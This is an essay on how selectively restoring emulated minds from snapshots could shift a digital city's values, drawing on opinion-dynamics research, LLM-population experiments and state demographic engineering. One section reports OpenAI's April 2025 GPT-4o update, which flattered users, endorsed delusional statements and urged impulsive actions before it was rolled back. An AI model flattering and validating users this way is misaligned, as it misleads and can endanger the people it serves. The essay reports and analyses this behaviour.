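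Major life events usually have little effect on political attitudes. Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, compared people in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom who went through one of six events, such as marriage, a first child, unemployment or retirement, with similar people who had not. Across 40 political attitudes, measured on scales from 0 to 1, the median effect was 0.01. Starting a first job was the main exception, with shifts of 0.08 to 0.10 on questions about immigration and a substantial fall in trust. These larger shifts were concentrated among people with little or moderate interest in politics.

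Education probably also reduces the effect of the snapshot's date. When Edelmann and colleagues compared Americans with and without a college degree, change mattered less among graduates on more than 80 percent of the items. So if the chip designer whom the committee wanted to restore from a six-year-old snapshot is a 45-year-old graduate, her politics are likely to be much the same in that snapshot as in a newer one. If she is 24, the older snapshot was taken when she was 18, and the differences are likely to be larger.

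### What a snapshot from before the catastrophe leaves out

All the snapshots in the digital city's archive were taken before the earthquake, and the latest ones lacked at most a year of ordinary life. A war or a slowly spreading software fault would be different, because residents might keep storing snapshots for years while it lasted. The restorer could then choose between snapshots of the same people from before the disaster and from after they had lived through it.

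Panel studies provide little evidence about how large that difference would be. Kiley and Vaisey's test misses a shock that moves everyone in the same direction. Keskintürk's comparison of people who did and did not go through a life event similarly subtracts out any change that both groups share. Both designs work well for measuring how unemployment affects people who lose their jobs, but a catastrophe that strikes a whole city leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

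The 2008 financial crisis is a much milder example. Confidence in banks and people's belief that they could find a good job were among the three items with the most lasting change in Kiley and Vaisey's data. (The third was confidence in the executive branch, where the president had changed between interviews.) In each case, what people were judging had changed, so they may have been learning new facts rather than acquiring new values. Americans restored from 2006 snapshots would wake with their pre-crash confidence in banks, and many would presumably lose it again when they learned about the crash.

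People restored from before a catastrophe could relearn some of its lessons from surviving records. After a war, for example, they could read which shelters failed and which officials ignored the warnings, but they would know this only secondhand. An engineer who killed her neighbours by skipping an inspection could accept that she had done it, but she would not feel the guilt that had made her careful. A neighbour who spent months asking for help that never came would wake with no grievance against the council. Neither could testify at an inquiry, because they would not remember what happened.

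The political effect could be large even if nobody's deeper priorities had changed. Suppose 60 percent of residents trusted the council before the war, and its conduct turned a third of those supporters against it, reducing trust to 40 percent. If the restorer revives everyone once from pre-war snapshots, the council regains its majority. Residents could still learn about its failures from the records, but the council may well keep those records.

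A committee might choose the earlier snapshots to spare people memories of terror and bereavement, and perhaps to prevent revenge. These motives can be sincere, but the same choice would suit a restorer who was partly to blame for the disaster, and residents would have trouble telling which motive was behind it. Whether the earlier or the later self has the better claim to be revived is a separate moral question.

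### Versions of an AI system

Two saved versions of an AI system can differ much more than two snapshots of a settled adult, because the developer may retrain the system in between. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

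OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

The cause was how OpenAI had trained the update. In training, the company scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Interconnects pointed out that the update produced a new set of weights. OpenAI's remedy therefore closely resembled restoring a mind from an older snapshot.

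The episode shows the risk of choosing a version by how much people like it. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had preferred it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. If residents of the digital city could try two versions of an AI official before choosing one, they might well pick the more flattering one.

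Such a choice has a larger effect when a mind has many copies. Suppose that half of the 100,000 minds in a restored city are copies of one AI system, and that two of its versions differ by 20 points on the security score. Choosing one version over the other moves the city's average by 10 points, about ten times the effect of restoring every resident from a ten-year-old snapshot in the earlier example. The 20-point difference is an assumption, because OpenAI gave no figure for how much more sycophantic the update was, and a tendency to flatter may not reflect a lasting aim.

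Returning to the old version presumably also removed the update's intended improvements, such as fresher data and better use of memory. The older model had no record of the failed update, but OpenAI's staff remembered it and began adding tests for sycophancy to their release process. If a restorer revived a whole city from backups made before a catastrophe, only the restorer and any survivors would remember the catastrophe and be able to learn from it.

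## Would the shift last once restored minds live together?

The Price equation describes a restored city only at the moment its residents wake. After that, they may change one another's values as they talk, argue, trade and vote, so the restorer's shift could grow, fade or change into a different shift. Researchers understand this process best for conventions, such as which of two words a group uses for the same thing, and know much less about how values spread.

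### The naming game

The naming game is the standard model of how a convention forms. *The Emergence of Consensus* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes it as follows. Each player starts with an empty list of names for an object. At every step, two players are picked at random, one as speaker and the other as hearer. The speaker says a random name from their list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that name, both players delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it to their list. No player sees the whole group or tries to bring it to agreement.

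Suppose the digital city rations power in the evening, and some residents call those hours "dim" while others call them "lull". A resident who knows only "lull" and hears "dim" then knows both words. If she hears "dim" again, she and the speaker both keep only "dim", so a complete switch takes at least two meetings.

The outcome depends on the undecided residents, who know both words. When one of them meets someone who knows only "dim", the two settle on "dim" three times out of four, because they fail to agree only if the undecided resident speaks and says "lull". Most undecided residents therefore settle on the more common word, which makes it more common still. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, everyone ends up using that word.

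Baronchelli compares this with a simpler process in which one member of each pair just copies the other. In that process, a word that 55 percent of people use has only a 55 percent chance of taking over, and agreement takes far longer in a large population. The outcome therefore depends as much on how people influence each other as on the starting numbers.

If conventions spread as they do in the naming game, conversation could enlarge a restorer's shift. Once a restorer had given a convention a slight majority, residents could spread it to everyone else by talking to one another. In the old city, 40 percent of residents put security first, compared with 55 percent of the first restored electorate. If the people who put security first also had their own word for the evening hours, that word would have died out in the old city but would take over in the new one.

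If the city's layout limited contact between restored neighbourhoods, they could keep different customs for a long time. Baronchelli describes a similar effect in an experiment where groups of up to 96 people tried to match each other's names for a face. The whole group agreed on one name when anyone could meet anyone, but separate clusters settled on different names when people met only their neighbours.

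### Critical mass

In the basic game, the smaller side always loses, but it can win if some of its members never give in. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models a population in which a few committed agents hold one opinion and everyone else starts with the other. The committed agents take part in conversations as usual but never change their opinion.

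The model has a sharp threshold when the committed group makes up just under 10 percent of the population. Slightly below it, about 65 percent of the population still hold only the old opinion, and the time until they give it up grows exponentially with the size of the population. Above the threshold, that time grows only with the logarithm of the population. In a city of 100,000, a committed group of 9 percent would in practice never convert everyone else, while one of 11 percent would do so quickly.

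Centola, Becker and colleagues looked for such a threshold among people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

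In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 percent or more, most of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

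The threshold was probably higher than in the earlier model because people remember more than their last few conversations. The participants behaved as if they were weighing their last 9 to 13 rounds. In the team's own model, a memory of that length gives a threshold of about 24 percent in large populations, and shorter memories lower it. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 percent to hold everywhere. Their participants had no attachment to the names, whereas people often care about established customs. But when the team made its simulated agents favour the old convention, the minority needed to be only slightly larger.

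### Populations of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had four language models play the same game, each in populations made up only of its own copies. Most populations had 24 agents, but those of one model had 48. To measure critical mass, the team started every agent with a memory of agreement on one of two letters, then added agents that always chose the other. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The agents could see only their last five rounds, or three in the larger populations, and their instructions did not mention a wider group.

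The thresholds ranged from 2 percent, or one agent out of 48, to 67 percent, which is a majority. Most of this range came from differences between models and between letters. Agents that had no preference on their first move still formed populations that favoured one letter, and the favoured letter was harder to overturn. With one model, populations dropped the less favoured letter even without committed agents.

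Critics argued that such results could be data leakage, meaning that the models were repeating patterns from their training text. They also called part of the outcome trivial, because the game's rules make an agent keep a word that has worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's team answered that it had deliberately used a standard game, and that the rules don't explain why unbiased agents collectively favour one word. This answers the second objection better than the first, but leakage matters less for a restored city, because AI copies would influence their neighbours in the same way wherever their habits came from.

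A later paper, *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), showed the imbalance between conventions more clearly. It combined experiments on four language models with a mathematical model of large populations to calculate how large a committed group must be to replace one word with another, for every pair among eight words for emotions. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3 percent could replace one word with another, but the reverse change needed more than 63 percent. For a different pair, the two thresholds were 21 and 29 percent. In a third case, the population abandoned one word without any committed agents, and no committed group was large enough to bring it back.

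A threshold therefore depends on which two options are being compared and is not a fixed property of a population. An auditor who counted the committed minds in a restored city could not tell whether they could win without also knowing which option the population leaned towards.

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) instead placed agents on networks. To simulate 10,000 agents, they replaced live language models with tables of the choices that four models make after each possible history. In the most uneven network, about half of the agents had four or five contacts, while the hubs, the best-connected 2.5 percent, had 36 to 100.

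The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 percent when they held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they were placed at random and 35 percent when they held the worst-connected positions. This order held for every model and pair of words, apart from ties. The thresholds varied widely. For the best-connected positions the mean was 9 percent, three times the median, and some conventions collapsed with no committed agents while others survived almost any number of them.

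### Copies that never keep what they learn

Regularly reset copies might act like a committed minority. This is an inference from the definition of a committed agent, since none of these experiments used resets. Shulman imagined emulations that work for a short time before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaces them. If an argument changed a copy's mind in the afternoon, its replacement could start the next morning with the old opinion. Their neighbours would keep whatever they had learned from the copies, so over many days influence would run mostly from the copies to their neighbours.

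Neighbours can still persuade a copy between resets, so it is not a perfect match for a committed agent. In the naming game, a copy that hears the rival word only once before its reset will never abandon its own word, although it may use both until then. A copy that runs for a month before its reset could spend most of that month using only the rival word. So the more often copies are reset, the more closely they resemble committed agents.

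The number of reset copies also matters. The chip designer's fifty copies would make up 0.05 percent of a city of 100,000, well below almost every threshold in these studies. The city would need about 10,000 reset copies to reach the threshold in Xie and colleagues' model, and 25,000 to reach the one that Centola and colleagues found in human groups. Copies of a single AI system would pass both thresholds if they made up half of the city's minds, and their owner might reset them merely to keep their work consistent.

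The result would change if some people were also committed to the old opinion. In Xie and colleagues' model nobody is, so the committed minority eventually wins, though it may take a very long time. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, used simpler agents that follow the local majority. A committed minority that moved around also won in many of their set-ups if the simulation ran long enough. A real city would contain stubborn people in both camps, and neither result shows that one camp would win there.

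### Who wakes first

The order of restoration could matter as well as the numbers. By the time the second year's residents wake, the first 100,000 will have spent a year running the power plants and sitting on the council. Newcomers will need their help to find work and housing, so the minds restored first may become the city's hubs. This is also an inference, because Passaro and colleagues fixed their networks in advance and did not study how an agent becomes a hub.

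Some evidence from online communities suggests that a core group of users can shape a community's norms. Baronchelli describes how Twitter users invented many ways to mark a quoted message before "RT" and "via" won. The winning markers came from active, well-connected users at the core of the community. Wikipedia's earliest users had a similar influence on its norms. In an experiment he also describes, groups of 36 people earned money if everyone chose the same colour. When half preferred one colour and half the other, and their positions were random, the groups agreed in 57 percent of trials. When the researchers paid a minority in well-connected positions more for one colour, the groups agreed in 89 percent.

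Passaro and colleagues found that hubs also settled on a convention slightly before other agents, even though they had taken part in about eight times as many meetings. Once most meetings were succeeding, the hubs' extra meetings accounted for their whole lead. If restored minds behave similarly, waking early would help only those who use the time to meet people. It would not help an engineer who woke on the first day but spent the year alone in a substation.

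### From words to values

People keep a convention because using a different one would leave them worse off. A resident who says "lull" when everyone else says "dim" has trouble making appointments. But someone who puts freedom first in a city that puts security first can hold that view without anyone's cooperation, though she may lose elections. The pressure that drives the naming game is therefore much weaker for values, so the thresholds of 10 or 25 percent are not estimates of the share of minds needed to change a city's values.

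Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, tested something closer to values. They told a language model that it had earlier answered yes or no to a question and how many of its ten peers disagreed, then asked it again. The 45 questions covered green energy, compulsory vaccination and responsible AI, and were phrased in terms of values, beliefs, attitudes, opinions or intentions. For example, one was whether the model valued green energy's benefits for society, and another was whether it intended to support national green energy policies.

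The models barely changed their answers under light peer pressure, shifted sharply around a threshold and then levelled off. Gemini 1.5 Flash needed more than 70 percent of its peers to disagree, while GPT-4o mini changed its answer even when the dissenters were a minority. The models rarely gave up a value they had affirmed but easily adopted one they had rejected. The pattern was reversed for attitudes. This suggests that persuasion can favour one side of a moral question regardless of how many hold each view. But the study tested how a model responds to the word "value" in a question, which is weak evidence about lasting priorities.

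In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had populations of 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. The populations started with equal camps, or with 30 or 10 percent who strongly agreed and the rest strongly opposed. In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard a neighbour's argument and could move one step towards the neighbour's opinion, move one step away or stay put.

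The outcome depended heavily on the model. Agents running on Google's Gemma 3 kept almost exactly the split they started with, even at 90 to 10, though they began to change their answers once they learned how opinion was divided among their neighbours. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.2 drifted towards answering "agree". When they mostly met the other camp, "agree" became the most common answer even though only ten of the 100 had started with it, but the original majority lasted when agents talked only within their own camp.

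The model's own leaning is a more likely explanation for the Llama result than the persuasiveness of the minority. Cau and colleagues had made agreement the minority position because earlier work suggested that language models readily accept positive statements. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites a related finding that agents told to argue for a view drift towards the model's own biases. In a city with many AI copies, conversation might therefore pull opinion towards the model's usual views, whatever balance the restorer had chosen.

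Human emulations would probably be harder to persuade than language models. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) cites a comparison with real discussions on more than a hundred topics, in which language models playing human roles converged more than the people did. The panel surveys also suggest this, since on most issues few adults made lasting changes to their views. A restored city of emulations might therefore agree on new words within weeks but stay divided over freedom and security for years. In that case, the shift in values would last mainly as long as the same minds made up the city.

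A city with both emulations and AI systems is harder to predict. Cau and colleagues mention research in which groups of AI agents changed users' stated opinions more than single agents did. Ashery and colleagues left to future work experiments on conventions in populations that mix people and AI systems.

### Later arrivals

The shift would end most simply if the missing residents returned. Suppose the committee eventually restores everyone in the digital city once, nobody changes their mind, and each later group is a random sample of those still in storage. The first 100,000 residents include 55,000 who put security first. About 38 percent of the other 900,000, or 345,000, do too. People who put security first would then lose their majority after about 43,000 more arrivals, which would take roughly five months at 100,000 arrivals a year.

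| Residents restored | Share who put security first |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 55% |
| 143,000 | 50% |
| 200,000 | 47% |
| 500,000 | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 40% |

An unrepresentative first wave could therefore be a temporary problem for the population's values. But the problem would last if the first residents used their majority to change who was restored next.

Even if the same people are eventually restored, the schedule can affect which conventions survive. If all 900,000 woke on the same day and still used the old city's word, they would outnumber the first residents nine to one and the old word would return. If they woke in monthly groups of about 8,000, each group would meet a large majority using the new word and would probably adopt it before the next group woke.

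### Divergence of copies

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post about Shulman's paper, Hanson argued that copies of one mind adapt to the tasks they do, and that it may be impossible to merge what they have learned back into one mind. He thought their values might diverge too, and that finding and removing the differences could be expensive.

A lineage would become a weaker voting bloc as its members' values diverged, but the shift could still last. If half of the chip designer's copies came to care more about security and half came to care less by the same amount, they would vote together less often, but their average would stay the same. The average would change only if their experiences pushed them in a common direction, as might happen if most of them did dangerous repair work.

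The copies' values might also change slowly. If emulations changed as little as the people in the panel surveys, a typical copy would move only about one point on the city's security scale in ten years of experience. But an emulation that ran a hundred times faster than a human brain would live through those ten years in about five weeks.

### Economic competition among copies

The restorer decides how many copies of each mind to start, but may not decide how many keep running. In the same post, Hanson described emulations that agree to the terms of their lives before anyone makes the copy. Each starts with certain resources, and its life ends when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Under such rules, the number of copies would come to depend on the labour market, and employers and lenders would reset w in the Price equation every year.

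Even a large shift could disappear this way. Suppose 84 percent of a restored city supports some policy, as in the example with 1,000 minds, but the opponents' lineages earn more and multiply 10 percent faster each year. The two sides would be equal in number after about 17 years. If the opponents multiplied 50 percent faster, they would be equal after about four.

The market would favour whatever values go with earning power, however, so it could strengthen the restorer's shift as easily as reverse it. If a committee restored the most skilled residents first, their lineages might also multiply fastest. A city could avoid this process by limiting copies or guaranteeing everyone hardware, although Hanson doubted in his early essay that many societies could restrain copying for long.

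Shulman and Hanson disagree about what competition would favour. Shulman expected his superorganisms to win because copies with shared aims can trust each other and work together easily. If he is right, a lineage the restorer favoured could hold together and grow. Hanson replied that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of those benefits at low cost, and that a group relying on brief copies of one central mind would innovate less.

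The dispute depends on how much people gain from sharing values when they can already make enforceable agreements. Shulman's strongest example is war, where no court enforces agreements and a group willing to lose most of its members has an advantage. Hanson's strongest example is ordinary work, where the copy with the best average across many tasks may be much worse at each one than a specialist. Hanson accepted that employers would often use copies of a single, intensely trained worker for a range of similar jobs, and that those copies would find it easier to agree on values. In the digital city, the chip designer's copies could therefore remain a bloc within the chip industry, alongside different blocs in farming, medicine and repair.

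## What have states achieved by choosing who lives where?

Market competition could change a restored population without anyone planning it, but governments have often changed populations on purpose. They have expelled some groups, settled others in their place and encouraged favoured families to have more children, usually to make a territory easier to hold. Many of these policies were crimes that killed large numbers of people. The policies also provide the closest historical evidence of what a restorer could achieve. Most of it concerns ethnic shares, which governments counted, and much less concerns values.

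### Demographic engineering

Demographic engineering is state action to change the make-up of a population. The political scientist John McGarry defined it in 1998 as "the state-directed movement of ethnic groups as a technique of conflict regulation". Myron Weiner and Michael Teitelbaum, in a 2001 book on political demography, also treated the state as the main actor and linked the practice to its search for security.

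The economist Milica Bookman used the term more broadly. *Demographic engineering and the struggle for power* describes a "war of numbers" between ethnic groups. Larger groups tend to get more seats in parliament, more public jobs and a bigger share of scarce resources, so each group tries to grow relative to the others. Their methods include expulsion and resettlement, policies on births, pressure to assimilate, economic pressure to leave, new borders and control of the census.

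Some of these methods don't require moving anyone. A government can redraw a border around the people it wants, or change census definitions so that fewer people count as members of a minority. Bookman called census manipulation the least intrusive method. In the 1990s, official sources in Bulgaria and Romania gave lower figures for their minorities than the minorities' home countries did. Albanians in Kosovo and Macedonia boycotted the census, which let them claim larger numbers than it showed.

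The demographer Paul Morland separates "hard" from "soft" demographic engineering. A summary of his book in the podcast directory Podcast Addict describes the hard form as "creating, moving or destroying people". The soft form changes identities, categories or borders. Selective restoration would be hard engineering because it creates running minds. A rule counting fifty copies of one designer as one resident would be soft.

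In *Interview with Kemal Kirişçi*, the Turkish political scientist complains that people use the term very loosely, and that he has yet to find a definition that would help anyone identify a real-world case.

States have also removed groups defined by something other than ethnicity. Ferrara (2011), in *Beyond Ethnic Cleansing*, uses the term "demographic surgery" for the removal of a whole category of people from a territory, however that category is defined. In 1919 and 1920 the Soviet government acted against the Cossacks, a social estate with special land rights, because it considered them politically hostile. In the early 1930s it did the same to better-off peasants on a much larger scale. Officials targeted these groups without assessing each person, often to prevent opposition rather than to punish it.

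Ferrara adds that governments often treated such removals as an emergency remedy in a crisis that seemed to threaten the state. Small committees set up for the purpose made many of the decisions, and governments carried them out by executive order, without a court or a real vote in parliament. The digital city's restorer would probably work in similar conditions, with little time and few people able to object.

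### China and the Soviet Union after 1959

The best measurements of where states change the local population come from the border between China and the Soviet Union. The two communist governments were allies until relations broke down in 1959, and they remained hostile until 1982. McNamee and Zhang (2019), in *Demographic Engineering and International Conflict*, used the break to test whether hostility between neighbouring states leads them to change who lives along their border.

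For China, McNamee and Zhang assembled yearly records of migration and population for 29 provinces from 1949 to 1985. Four of the provinces bordered the Soviet Union. They measured how much the border provinces changed when relations broke down, then subtracted the change in the other provinces over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected all of China equally. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, the remaining difference is the effect of the split on the border provinces.

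By this estimate, the split added about 340,000 people to each border province, which had 10 million people on average. The famine of the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, might have distorted the comparison, so McNamee and Zhang took account of death rates and grain production. They also looked at the end of the split, long after the famine. Migration to the border provinces fell disproportionately after 1982, as expected if hostility had been driving it.

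Records from 80 counties in Xinjiang, in China's far west, show whom the government targeted. The number of ethnic Russians fell by an average of 108 per county, or 47 percent. It fell most near the northern border, which crosses low pasture, and less in the south, where the border runs through mountains. The share of Han Chinese, the country's majority, rose about twice as much in counties on the lowland border as elsewhere in Xinjiang. Formal disputes over the exact border line made no difference.

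China targeted Russians in Xinjiang for expulsion, but not the much larger Kazakh and Uyghur minorities, who also had relatives across the Soviet border. When about 75,000 Kazakhs and Uyghurs fled to the Soviet Union in 1962, China sealed the border to stop others from following. McNamee and Zhang conclude that China targeted Russians because Russians governed the Soviet Union. A government in a conflict knows little about what individuals think, so it uses ethnicity as a sign of loyalty.

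Soviet data fit the same account but are weaker, because they come from only five censuses between 1939 and 1989. In the four Russian Far East regions that bordered China, the split was associated with 157,000 to 240,000 additional ethnic Russians per region and a fall of about 35 percent in the Chinese population. McNamee and Zhang acknowledge that they cannot firmly attribute these changes to the split.

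Over a longer period, the Han share of Xinjiang's population rose from 7 percent in 1953 to about 41 percent in 1982. The ratio of Han to non-Han residents grew about ninefold, slightly more than the eightfold favouritism in the odds calculation for the archive of 1,000 minds. China took three decades to make this change, but a restorer could make one as large on the first day.

These figures count people by ethnicity and do not show whether anybody's loyalties changed. The settlers also had little opportunity to influence their neighbours. During the Mao era, about 80 percent of Han migrants to Xinjiang joined a paramilitary organisation that ran state farms and its own schools and clinics, almost entirely apart from the local population. The two groups could therefore keep different customs, like the clusters in the face-naming experiment.

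### Turkey's rule of dispersal

With the Settlement Law of June 1934, Turkey tried to change people by choosing their neighbours. The interior minister, Şükrü Kaya, told parliament that the law would create a country whose people spoke one language and thought "in the same way".

Ülker's *Assimilation, Security and Geographical Nationalization in Interwar Turkey* describes how the law divided the country into zones. In some, the government wanted to concentrate people of "Turkish culture", which officials understood to mean Muslims who spoke only Turkish. It set aside others for people it wanted to assimilate, and planned to keep a few areas empty for military, political or health reasons. A 1939 decree on the mainly Kurdish east barred people who did not speak Turkish from resettling near the main railways, roads and mines, or within 25 kilometres of the border.

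According to Görücü (2020), in *1934 İSKÂN KANUNU*, Article 11 of Turkey's 1934 Settlement Law prohibited people whose mother tongue was not Turkish from clustering in a village, a neighbourhood or a line of work. The government could disperse them by moving them elsewhere, though not as a group, and could even take away their citizenship. The law also treated married children and grandchildren as separate families for settlement, which made it easier to split up large non-Turkish families.

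Article 11 of Turkey's 1934 Settlement Law limited foreigners to 10 percent of the population within a town's boundaries. This limit is often misreported as applying to everyone who was not culturally Turkish, including Kurds. Öztan (2020), in *Settlement Law of 1934*, traces the error to a historian's mistranslation of the word for "foreigners". Popular accounts also mention a 5 percent limit on resettled Kurds, which appears to go back to late Ottoman policy. For Turkish citizens who spoke other languages, Article 11 called for dispersal rather than a percentage limit and left the details to the government.

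The parliamentary committee had considered going further. Görücü quotes its report, which describes a plan to ban other languages first in public places, then in shared indoor spaces and finally in homes, with deadlines of five, ten or twenty years. The committee dropped the plan, partly because it wanted to draw these citizens closer, not offend them.

The Price equation would not detect dispersal. Suppose the digital city's restorer revives every resident once, so that the share of each opinion stays the same, but scatters one political group across the city and lets another live together. The covariance and snapshot terms would both be zero. The scattered group would still find it harder to organise, and its customs would be more likely to disappear, because its members would mostly meet people who did not share them. An auditor would therefore need to know where residents live as well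 as who they are.

It is unknown whether dispersal changed how anyone in Turkey thought. Ülker warns that in most cases the surviving sources don't even show how officials applied the law. The figures that exist show that resettlement fell far short of the plan. In 1925 the government planned to settle half a million loyal people among the Kurds within ten years. By November 1937, according to a newspaper report that Öztan cites, only 6,785 of 136,503 Muslim immigrants from the Balkans had gone to the eastern provinces. More than half had gone to Thrace, in the far west.

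Öztan gives two reasons for this. The government had come to fear Bulgaria and Italy more than a Kurdish revolt, so it wanted loyal settlers in the west. In the east, officials struggled to find builders who would work during the short construction season. A restorer's plan might change in the same way if a new danger appeared or the hardware arrived late.

### Did values change too?

A few economists have looked for changes in values, not only in ethnic shares. Their best-known case involves no government plan at all.

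Between the mid-nineteenth century and the 1920s, more than two million people left Scandinavia, most of them for North America. In *Those Who Stayed*, the economist Anne Sofie Beck Knudsen asked whether the emigrants were more individualistic than the people they left behind. Nobody surveyed them at the time, so she linked census records to passenger lists and looked for signs of individualism in their childhood homes. Children were more likely to emigrate later if their parents gave them unusual names, if they grew up in a nuclear family and if the family had weak ties to the parents' birthplaces.

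The pattern was weaker among people who left in groups or already had contacts abroad. This supports Knudsen's explanation that individualists lose less by leaving friends and relatives behind. She also found that districts with more emigration became less individualistic afterwards, and that the difference lasted into later generations because parents who stayed passed on their outlook.

The main doubt is that a common first name is only weak evidence of conformity. Districts that lost many people also differed in their economies. The direct effect of the departures was probably modest. When people leave, the average among those who remain falls by the fraction who left times the gap between leavers and stayers. If a quarter of a population leaves, and the leavers score 0.2 standard deviations higher than the stayers, the average falls by 0.05 standard deviations. On the digital city's security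 scale, that is less than one point, compared with 7.9 points when the committee restores only the most skilled tenth. The gap of 0.2 is an assumption, but a restorer could have a much larger effect because emigration removes a minority, while the first year of restoration leaves nine tenths of the city in storage.

The American frontier provides evidence about places that received settlers. In *Frontier Culture* (2020), Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse counted how many years between 1790 and 1890 each US county was on the frontier, meaning thinly settled and close to the advancing line of settlement. In the nineteenth century, unusual children's names were more common in counties that had spent longer on the frontier. Today, residents of those counties are more opposed to redistribution and regulation, and each additional decade on the frontier is associated with a Republican vote share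 about two percentage points higher.

Selective migration seems to explain part of this, because individualists were more likely to move west. But Bazzi and his co-authors also think frontier life rewarded self-reliance and made effort seem worthwhile, so it may have changed people after they arrived. The two causes are hard to separate a century later, and land, climate and the later economy may account for some of the difference between counties. Both causes could work together in a restored city. A committee that revives independent-minded engineers to repair a half-ruined city would be selecting for self-reliance and also rewarding it.

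Indonesia's transmigration programme comes closer to a deliberate choice of neighbours. In the 1980s the government moved about two million volunteers from crowded islands such as Java and Bali to hundreds of new villages elsewhere. Each village's ethnic mix depended a good deal on who was available when the village opened, and officials did not plan it carefully. In *Unity in Diversity?* (2019), Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues used this unplanned variation to study how the mix affected people's attachment to the nation and to their own ethnic group.

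In villages with many small groups, people were more likely to speak the national language at home, marry outside their group and give their children names that did not mark their ethnicity. In villages with a few large groups, people became more attached to their ethnic group and integrated less. A plausible reason is that members of a small group have to deal with outsiders every day, while members of a large group can avoid them and see other large groups as rivals. Both effects were weaker where groups lived in separate parts of the village.

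Language, marriage and names are indirect measures of identity, and the settlers had all volunteered, so the result may not carry over to people whom a government moves by force. It does raise a problem for a restorer who tries to be fair by balancing supporters and opponents of a policy, because this would create the kind of population in which group loyalties hardened in Indonesia. The danger would presumably be lower if the residents also belonged to many smaller groups that each included both supporters and opponents.

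A purge, the opposite of settlement, tries to remove an outlook along with the people who hold it. China's communist government took land and status from landlords and rich peasants around 1950, and the Cultural Revolution later closed many of the schools and universities that might have helped their children regain their position. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues combined local archives with modern surveys to compare the grandchildren of this elite with other Chinese people of the same generation.

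The revolutions made people more equal for a time. But the elite's grandchildren now earn about 16 percent more than others and have about 11 percent more years of schooling. They are also more individualistic, mind inequality less and are more likely to believe that hard work leads to success. The researchers think that families passed these values on at home, where the state could not easily interfere.

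That interpretation is open to question because richer people in many countries hold similar views, so the grandchildren's values may result from their income instead of explaining it. The surveys also miss families that left no descendants. Even so, the study suggests that a purge that spares families can fail to remove their outlook. A restorer's exclusion would be more complete while it lasted, because minds in storage cannot pass on their outlook by raising children or talking to people.

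### Settlers leave and victims remember

Settlement policies often fail because people don't stay. In *Settling for Less* (2023), Lachlan McNamee argues that states want settlers on disputed frontiers, but that the richer a state grows, the harder it is to find them. Once cities offer good jobs, few people want a farm in a remote province. Australia, for example, had little success attracting settlers to the lands it most wanted to fill.

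A smaller reversal occurred in Xinjiang, where the Han share of the population fell from about 41 percent in 1982 to 38 percent in 1990, after state-sponsored mass settlement ended. Turkey's lawmakers seem to have expected settlers to leave. The 1934 law required settlers to stay for ten years and, during that time, barred them from selling the property they had received.

A restorer might have less trouble with this, since a restored resident cannot go anywhere without a computer to run on. If one company owned all the hardware, nobody could leave without its consent. If other cities had spare machines and would accept newcomers, the residents with the most valuable skills would probably leave first.

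Settlers who stay may develop politics that the government never intended, even if it chose them for their national loyalty. In the 1920s Romania settled Aromanians, a people from the southern Balkans who speak a language related to Romanian, in southern Dobruja. Romania had recently acquired the region, where most people were Bulgarian, and wanted loyal residents there. According to Öztan, the settlers had to share houses and land with local families, and from 1930 many turned to a Romanian fascist movement that opposed the existing order and took up their grievances.

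Removing a group can also strengthen someone other than the state. In 1915 the Russian Empire deported hundreds of thousands of Germans and Jews from its western borderlands, intending to make the region safer. Ferrara points out that other nationalities then took over the deportees' economic and social roles, which strengthened those nationalities' claims to the region. They later played a considerable part in the revolution of 1917.

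People who survive persecution may also hold on to their identity more firmly. In May 1944 the Soviet government deported the Crimean Tatars to Central Asia and the Urals, accusing them of collaborating with the German occupiers, and many died of hunger and disease. In 2014, Noam Lupu and Leonid Peisakhin surveyed three generations of Crimean Tatar families for *The Legacy of Political Violence across Generations*. All the families had been deported, so they compared those that lost more relatives with those that lost fewer, arguing that who died was largely a matter of chance.

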